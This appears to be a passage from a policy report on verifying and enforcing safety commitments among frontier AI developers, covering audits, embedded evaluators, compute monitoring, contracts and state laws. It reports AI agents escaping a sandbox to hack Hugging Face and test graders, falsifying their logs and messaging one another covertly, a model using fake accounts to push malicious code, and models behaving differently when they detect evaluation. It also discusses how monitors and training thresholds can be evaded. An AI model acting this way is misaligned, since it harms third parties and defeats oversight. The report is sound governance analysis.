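- Describe findings, not intentions. "This attack defeats our safeguards" is useful and fairly safe, but "We will wait until March if you will" could be the start of an unlawful agreement.
- Let each company decide separately, after the meeting, what to do about its own models, and keep a record of its reasons.
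- When the group judges a particular product, exclude the maker's competitors from the decision and allow an appeal.
- If the conversation turns to a joint delay, object, leave, and make sure the minutes record it.
- Have a lawyer check public statements about the meeting, including social media posts by chief executives.
- Do not agree on a pause until the lawyers can name the law, order or exemption that permits it.

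## Checking that members comply

After lawyers approve an agreement, its members still have to find out whether the others are keeping it. The evidence they can look for depends on the kind of promise.

| What a member promised | Evidence that can show it | What may remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| To run the agreed tests | Complete test logs, the exact version of the model, and an outsider's repeat of some tests | Whether the developer tried hard enough to bring out the model's full abilities |
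| To keep safeguards in place | Settings of the live system, and an outsider's attempts to get past them | Whether the safeguards also cover models that only employees use |
| To stop or delay training | Job records, power use and chip activity | What the chips were computing |
| To report incidents | Records of what AI agents did, staff messages, and complaints from victims | What happened in records that nobody searched |

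Proving that something happened is much easier than proving that it did not. A developer can show that it ran a test by handing over the log, but to show that it is not training a forbidden model, it has to account for every large group of chips it controls.

### What each kind of check can miss

Self-reporting is the check that takes the least effort, but it fails if the developer is dishonest or looks in the wrong place. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an outside nonprofit evaluator, and found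 a fourth incident dating from January. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic had little reason to hide a fourth incident after admitting three, so the omission was probably an honest mistake.

A developer can also report an incident truthfully but leave out much of what others need to know. OpenAI published a technical report on the July attack in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that OpenAI's account mostly confirmed what people already knew and lacked self-reflection about the company's decisions and safety culture. The nonprofits' report alarmed him far more. Amodei linked to that report when he wrote that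 the agents had sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated them.

In a document audit, an outsider compares a company's records with its rules. This can reveal a missing approval or a weak argument, but not whether a documented safeguard works in practice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on Anthropic's report, says the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The gap affected its protection against chemical and biological misuse. An auditor who read only the company's policies would probably have recorded the safeguard as working. Sending trial requests through the live system would have given the auditor a better chance of finding the gap.

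Outside testing can reveal model behaviour that no document mentions. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

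But a test covers only the model and the tasks that the tester has. When METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic for a more confident assessment. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether the newer models had improved through training or had noticed the evaluation.

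### Monitoring computing use

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and draws a lot of power, so a cloud provider or an electricity meter can detect it without anyone reading the developer's code. Monitoring computing use is therefore the natural way to check whether developers have kept a promise to stop training. It is a poor way to check their other promises, because it cannot show whether a model is dangerous or whether its safeguards work.

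Monitors who track only training computation can also miss highly capable models. The legal thresholds that Ansari reviews all count the computation used in training, and he cites four ways to build such a model without crossing them. A developer can refine a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, enlarge an existing one, or let a finished model do more computation each time it answers, which requires no extra training. In Ansari's example, an ability that requires 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. A monitor that looked only for training runs above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would miss the second model.

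A group could also monitor how finished models are used, but recording individual queries would intrude on customers' privacy. Training has become harder to distinguish from ordinary use because developers now train models partly by having them attempt millions of tasks. To check a promise to stop training, a monitor would therefore need the developer's job records as well as its power readings, and someone inside the company who could confirm that the records were accurate.

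### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator embedded in a company can choose what to examine, question the engineer who wrote the code, and follow up on an odd answer the same day. Under Amodei's September plan, these evaluators would check the company's finished models and also how it trains them, which outside testers rarely see.

Anthropic began to carry out the plan on 15 October 2026. It gave six METR employees company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)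 reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Six people cannot read 481 million transcripts, so they have to search them with software. Anthropic did this when it had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. If Claude tends to overlook the kinds of misconduct it commits itself, evaluators who relied on it would tend to miss them too.

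Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, but no team with comparable ongoing access appears to have started work there or at the other signatories of the White House accord. OpenAI has worked with METR on individual projects. It took part, with Anthropic, Google and Meta, in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. The accord would let a company hire an auditor for a single visit. Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and audits.

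Amodei takes banking as his precedent. Two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, keep teams of examiners at the country's largest banks. A bank cannot refuse or dismiss the examiners, and the regulators can order it to change its conduct. The examiners' findings mostly stay confidential. METR's position at Anthropic is nearly the opposite, as it can tell the public what it thinks but cannot order the company to do anything.

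More than a hundred examiners were assigned to JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when its London traders lost about $6 billion, but a Senate inquiry later found that the bank had kept important information from them. Evaluators embedded in AI companies therefore need the right to look for information themselves, and companies that mislead them need to face some penalty.

### What the evaluators may publish

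Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about risk, but it can remove non-public information from METR's reports. METR may disclose the removal and whether any finding depends significantly on the missing material.

These terms had their first serious test on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

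The private material changed what a reader would conclude. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version of the same report Anthropic called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a joint pause had depended on that threshold, rivals who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect that the pause was due.

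In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so investigators should first produce concrete evidence about what companies do. Publishing that evidence also lets outside scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

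Her case is strong, but Anthropic also has a strong reason to redact. A detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help rivals go faster, which a pacing agreement is meant to prevent. A group could serve both aims by appointing a second evaluator to read the unredacted report and tell members whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

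An auditor who depends on the company for fees or access has a reason to be gentle. The White House accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator at each company, but it does little to reduce this dependence:

| Auditor | Who chooses? | Who pays? | Who can end the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the accord | The company | Presumably the company, as the accord creates no other source of money | The company |
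| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, by withdrawing access |
| Financial auditor of a listed US company | A board committee of independent directors | The company, on terms the committee sets | The committee, but the company must announce the change |
| Bank examiner | A public agency | The agency | The agency |

The accord's signatories could adopt a disclosure rule from financial auditing. When a listed American company changes its auditor, it must tell investors within four business days and disclose certain disagreements with the outgoing auditor. That auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Under a similar rule, an AI company could still dismiss a safety auditor that had criticized it, but it would have to disclose the change publicly.

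The accord's independent board committees would be the obvious choice to hire the auditors, since their members do not run the companies. However, the companies have promised only to try to convene these committees by the end of January, a month after the auditors are due. Where no suitable committee exists yet, managers will probably choose the auditor who checks their work.

METR avoids the most obvious financial conflict. It is funded mainly by donations, has taken no money from AI companies, and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. Its funding therefore partly addresses the worry that people with a stake in Anthropic would pay evaluators' salaries.

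*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Some METR employees have close friends at AI companies, and METR works in a shared research centre that also houses some of those companies' staff. METR disclosed these ties itself, but Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside. Those rules are a sensible aim, although very few people can evaluate frontier models and many of them know one another. Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is the more serious weakness, because stricter rules about friendships would not remove it.

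The same questions apply to METR's colleagues. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Accenture has had a partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate clients, so it has more to lose than METR from an unfavourable finding. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, can also request an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

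### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR provided the best test so far of what an outside review can establish when it examined the claim that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their findings on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards are likely to limit much of any danger that remains.

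The three METR reviewers saw the internal version of this report and nothing else. They started before Anthropic set up its embedded scheme, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part but did neither, and its comments led to only minor changes.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards or alignment training. A model that cannot carry out a long secret plan is fairly safe even if its aims are bad and its monitors are poor. As models become more capable, this reassurance weakens and safety depends more on safeguards and alignment training. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

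Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A method that might miss a serious danger gives only weak evidence of safety when it finds none, so a group should not treat this result as proof of safety.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding them, for whatever reason, made Anthropic look safer to its rivals than to METR.

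METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research. Outside reviewers can evidently criticise a developer's reasoning and publish the result, but they have more difficulty establishing facts that the developer has left out. For example, a reviewer who has only a company's report cannot tell whether the company secretly restarted a training run.

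### Repeated checks and shared blind spots

Even a weak check becomes useful if inspectors repeat it and each attempt has a fresh chance of success. Suppose a developer hides a breach for a year, and each quarterly check finds it with probability 0.3. Each check misses it with probability 0.7, so four independent checks find it with probability

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76.

The checks are independent only if one inspector's failure to find a breach doesn't change the chance that the next inspector will miss it too. Suppose instead that 40 percent of breaches happen where the inspectors never look, perhaps on a computer system they can't access. Each check finds half of the other breaches, so a single check still succeeds 30 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of four checks finds the breach is now 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 0.56, and more checks can't raise it above 0.6. If every check repeats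 the first one's work, the chance stays at 0.3.

| Number of checks | Independent checks | 40 percent of breaches out of sight | Every check repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 56% | 30% |
| 8 | 94% | 60% | 30% |

Blind spots also increase the sanction needed to deter a breach. If the group punishes every breach it finds, deterring a breach worth $2 billion takes a sanction of $2.6 billion with four independent checks, $3.6 billion with the partial blind spot, and $6.7 billion if the checks repeat one another.

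Repeated checks can realistically all miss the same problem. Anthropic's classifier gap lasted long enough to go undetected through three quarterly audits that looked only at documents. A model that recognises one safety test may also recognise the next three.

Adding a different kind of check therefore helps more than repeating the same one. In the example with the blind spot, four more of the same checks raise the chance of detection from 56 to 60 percent. A single new check that finds three in ten breaches wherever they happen, perhaps using power records or a whistleblower line, raises it to 69 percent.

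A breach may also end before the inspectors return. Inspectors who visit quarterly would check only once or twice during a forbidden four-month training run. The agreement should therefore require members to keep job records for several years so that inspectors can find the run later, although the developer will already have the model.

### One auditor for several rivals

An auditor that checks several rival developers learns secrets that would be very valuable to their competitors. METR already works with several competing developers and has described how it keeps their information separate (METR, 2026).

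METR sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted even within METR. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff say "playful-panda lab" instead of naming its developer. Only the researchers who evaluate a model can see its answers. New employees practise responding to awkward questions, because even an innocent reply can give something away. For example, if someone confirms that METR does not have access to one company's model, a listener may work out whose model it has.

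Staff must also base their comments about AI companies on public information. This rule protects clients, but a safety group would need an exception, since an auditor who finds a breach must be able to tell the other members. The agreement should specify in advance what the auditor may disclose. For example, the auditor could report that a named member had failed a particular test, and what it had been unable to check, without revealing the model's design, training schedule or launch date. Withholding those details would also reduce the risk under competition law.

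Strict separation reduces safety because a team that discovers a way to hide training at one company cannot easily warn the team inspecting another. A small central group at the auditor could turn these discoveries into general instructions, such as checking a certain kind of job record at every company, without revealing their source.

A common auditor would also be a target for thieves. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An auditor that holds several developers' secrets needs security comparable to theirs. It can reduce the risk by examining the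 most sensitive material on each developer's premises and taking away only its conclusions.

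## Responding to a breach

An auditor's finding has little effect unless the group has agreed in advance how to respond. Otherwise, the members have to devise a procedure during their first serious dispute, when each member already knows which rules would favor its own side.

### From suspicion to published decision

A fair procedure has seven steps:

1. The auditor or another member tells the developer in writing which clause it may have broken, and the developer must preserve its records.
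2. An investigator with a right to see those records establishes what happened, by a fixed date.
3. Someone who neither works for the developer nor competes with it decides whether the facts amount to a breach.
4. The developer gets a short period to put things right.
5. The body imposes a sanction that fits the seriousness of the breach and the developer's record.
6. A different panel hears any appeal, while safety measures stay in force.
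7. The body publishes the decision and its reasons, leaving out technical secrets.

Deciding whether a breach occurred could take weeks, so the investigator also needs the power to order a temporary pause on the first day. If a pause costs $5 million a day and the hearing takes ten days, a false alarm costs an innocent developer $50 million. The group could reimburse the developer from a common fund, which would make developers less likely to resist a pause and investigators less likely to order one on a rumour.

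Correction works for a late report but less well for a forbidden training run, because the developer already has the model. The group can at most make the developer lock the model away or delete it.

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) studied communities that share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In those that lasted, a first offence usually brought a small penalty and repeated offences brought larger ones. This keeps people in the group after an honest mistake, but it works only if no single offence is very profitable. A developer that stood to gain $2 billion from a breach could simply accept a small first penalty. A consortium might therefore fine a member $1 million for its first missed deadline and $10 million for its third, but impose the full sanction for a first forbidden training run.

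Public authorities can already take most of these steps when a developer breaks the law, but there are gaps when the developer has broken only a promise to its rivals.

| Step | Who can do it for AI developers today | What the industry lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Anyone who discovers a breach; California and the EU require reports of some incidents | A duty to tell the other developers |
| Fact-finding | Courts and regulators, by legal demand; METR, where a company lets it in | An investigator that other members can send |
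| Decision | Courts and regulators, on breaches of law | Anyone who can rule on the White House accord |
| Correction | Courts, by order; companies, by choice | Agreed deadlines |
| Sanction | Courts and regulators | An agreed scale of penalties |
| Appeal | Higher courts | A fast appeal to independent experts |
| Publication | Courts, regulators and evaluators, sometimes with redactions | A duty to publish findings |

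The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could fill several of these gaps, but only if its founders give it powers they have not yet defined.

### Turning a promise into a contract

American courts generally enforce a promise as a contract if its terms are reasonably definite and the other side gave something in return. Another promise is enough. If Google promises to run certain tests in exchange for OpenAI's promise to run them too, each has given the other something of value.

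A court will not enforce a company's promise if the company keeps the right to drop it whenever it likes. Google DeepMind's clause making its safeguards depend on what the rest of the field does would come close to being such a promise. The White House accord would probably be unenforceable too, since its terms are vague and the companies may have made six separate promises rather than exchanging promises.

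Normally, only the parties to a contract and anyone they clearly meant to benefit can sue over it. The general public seldom qualifies. A consortium should therefore sign the contract itself, so that its staff can bring a case against a member without waiting for a rival to sue.

The usual remedy is money to cover the loss that the breach caused. Rivals would struggle to prove that loss, because nobody can say exactly what they would have earned if a competitor had not trained a particular model. The parties can therefore fix a sum in the contract in advance, called liquidated damages. American courts enforce the sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, but not if it is a penalty meant to frighten the other side into performing.

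This rule is a serious obstacle to deterrence. The $5 billion sanction in the earlier example was based on the developer's gain and its chance of escaping detection, not on anyone's loss. If five other members could reasonably expect to lose $300 million each, a court might allow $1.5 billion and reject the rest. If a member must forfeit a large deposit for any serious breach, a court might limit that forfeiture too.

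English law is more willing to enforce a fixed charge for breach that exceeds the loss. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park, although the operator had lost nothing, because the operator had a legitimate interest in making drivers leave. Developers could choose English law for their contract, and they would have a stronger argument than the car park operator that they need compliance rather than compensation.

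Members could also ask a court to order another member to stop training, or agree to take disputes to private arbitrators. The parties can choose arbitrators who understand AI, and some arbitration bodies can appoint an emergency arbitrator within days. More than 170 countries have also agreed to enforce arbitrators' decisions under the 1958 New York Convention, which would matter if a Chinese developer joined. Neither option would make a contract enforceable if it broke competition law.

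### False claims to customers and investors

A developer that advertises a safety practice it does not follow can break the law even if it has no contract with anyone. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, and the agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

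The FTC built much of its privacy enforcement on this rule. Companies published privacy policies, often voluntarily, and the agency took action when they broke them. A first case usually ends in an order, and the company faces large fines if it then violates the order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. That fine equals the sanction in the earlier example, but reaching it took two cases and seven years.

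The US Federal Trade Commission can sometimes take away what a company gained. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A similar order against an AI developer could remove much of the profit from a breach.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency had begun investigating that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received such demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The demands are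 compulsory but are not accusations of wrongdoing. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

Investors can also sue over false safety statements. Shareholders in an ordinary federal fraud suit must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. They do not have to show this if the statement was in the registration document for a new share sale and they bought shares covered by that document. Anthropic filed such a document in October 2026, so what it wrote there about its safety practices carries more legal risk than a blog post. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX after a fatal crash.

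Courts tend to dismiss vague assurances such as "safety is our priority" as sales talk, so a company that states exactly what it will do risks more liability than one that stays vague. This gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, even though it makes the commitment useless.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two state laws make a developer's own safety framework enforceable. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, as the law firm Davis Polk explains.

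| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who can face penalties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year | The same |
| Is departing from one's own framework a violation? | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
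| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general and the Department of Financial Services |
| Enforcement so far | No known penalty | None, as the law is not yet in force |

The division of enforcement work between New York's attorney general and its financial regulator is not entirely clear. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes penalties that the attorney general can seek, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the financial regulator also has broad power to make and enforce rules.

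A group of developers could use both laws to bind its members. If each member copied the agreed clause into its published framework, the attorney general could penalise any member that ignored it, without anyone having to prove that a contract existed. A member could still escape the clause by revising its framework, but not secretly, because California requires developers to publish and explain important changes within 30 days.

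Nobody has yet tested how firmly California will enforce SB 53. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. No penalty appears to have followed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying".

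### How the fines compare with the gains

The maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, equals about 18 hours of sales for the smallest company that these penalties cover, and 53 minutes for one that sells $10 billion a year. If the larger company skipped a required test and released a model three weeks early, and the model raised its sales by a tenth, it would bring in an extra $58 million in sales over those weeks, nearly 60 times the maximum penalty.

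The gap is much wider for a serious breach. To reach the $5 billion sanction, California would have to prove 5,000 violations and get the maximum penalty for each. New York would need almost 1,700. A court might count each day of a continuing breach separately, but a full year at $1 million a day comes to only $365 million. Under the EU's general-purpose AI rules, the maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in turnover would be $300 million.

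Lawmakers chose these low figures over higher ones. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) records that New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million. Even these higher maximums would not have deterred a breach worth billions. The laws are more useful for establishing publicly that a company broke its commitments, which customers, investors and courts can act on.

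### The attack on Hugging Face

The response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows which of the seven steps work today.

OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself and announced it on 16 July, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests.

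Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that it then traced the attack to its agents and notified Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Either way, OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant.

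SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to California. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). But most categories of incident require actual injury, death or catastrophic harm. The agents had falsified some of their own activity logs, but the category covering models that deceive their developers excludes deception during an evaluation. A state official told lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

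#### OpenAI's pause and METR's investigation

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. It linked the pause to both the attack and Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the attack. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had rated Astra a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI's framework required it to pause development at that level. This is a rare case of a developer reaching its own limit and stopping. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

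OpenAI then rewrote its rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule would also suit a collective agreement, because it makes pausing the default while people argue about the facts.

OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days on its premises and concentrated on the week of the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted. Their report is good evidence about what the agents did. But Mission Local found that they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated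 and fixed the problem. The inquiry therefore left out much of what another developer would want to know before deciding whether OpenAI had broken a safety agreement. The journalists Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found these limits more frightening than the attack.

#### Demands and lawsuits

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish its agents' records and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* notes that neither request was a lawsuit.

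Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that the agents had not attacked, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the suit's two main legal grounds. California's computer crime law forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing such access. A newer law prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

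OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The nonprofit does face two difficulties. Ruling out the autonomy defence does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and under the computer crime law, the right to sue belongs to the owners of the affected computers and data.

Governments began with requests. On 3 August, 15 states jointly demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month.

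On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI and its foundation. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about how carefully it tested its models, and answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted documents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

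The first page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, take any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties could total up to $400,000. If it counted every misleading message that reached a customer, they could be far higher. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson that was similarly based on about 240,000 deceptive communications about medical implants.

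#### Which responses were compulsory

| Response | Did anyone have to do it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI disclosed the attack | Not under SB 53, though EU law may have required a report to the AI Office |
| Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents of their own | Not under SB 53 |
| OpenAI paused some training | Its framework required a pause for Astra, and SB 53 penalises departures from a framework |
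| METR and Redwood investigated | No; OpenAI invited them and agreed the limits |
| OpenAI answered the 15 states | No, unless one of them issued a legal demand |
| OpenAI answered the subpoenas from California and the FTC | Yes, although it can dispute how much it must hand over |
| OpenAI defends the two lawsuits | It must respond or risk losing by default |

Every compulsory measure came from a government or a court. Other developers had no agreed right to question OpenAI or inspect its repairs. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that, in the weeks after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously resisted.

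### Punishing failures without discouraging disclosure

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the state's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. His objection points to a real problem, since a developer that reports its failures gives prosecutors and rivals material to use against it, while one that keeps quiet may look safer.

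Suppose a hidden incident has a 40 percent chance of coming to light, and the penalty is $100 million whether or not the developer reported it. Reporting costs $100 million, but hiding costs $40 million on average. To make reporting cheaper, the group must raise the penalty for concealment above $250 million or cut the penalty for reported incidents below $40 million.

A lower penalty for reported incidents gives developers less reason to prevent them. A consortium can limit this effect by waiving the fine for developers that report promptly, while still requiring them to fix the fault and compensate the victims. A developer would lose the waiver if it had been reckless or had already had the same failure.

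American aviation has worked in a similar way since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can send a confidential report to NASA within ten days, and the aviation regulator will normally waive the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA removes names from the reports before telling other pilots about the danger.

SB 53 has parts of such a system. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and Latham & Watkins says that employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue. New York's amended law no longer has its own protection for such employees. Whistleblowers help by making concealment riskier. If they raise the chance of discovery from 40 to 70 percent, the penalty needed to deter concealment in the example falls from $250 million to about $143 million.

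California sets the same $1 million maximum fine for hiding an incident as for any other violation. If the chance of discovery is 40 percent, a developer that hides an incident faces an average fine of at most $400,000, far less than the cost of the bad publicity it might avoid. A much higher maximum for concealment would remove this incentive without punishing honest developers more harshly.

The objection also applies only partly to California's suit. Bonta accuses OpenAI of losing control of its agents, misleading the public and withholding information from investigators. If he proves the last two accusations, penalizing OpenAI for them would encourage disclosure. A penalty for the 27 incidents that OpenAI made public would be harder to defend, unless OpenAI ignored lessons it should have learned from the earlier ones.
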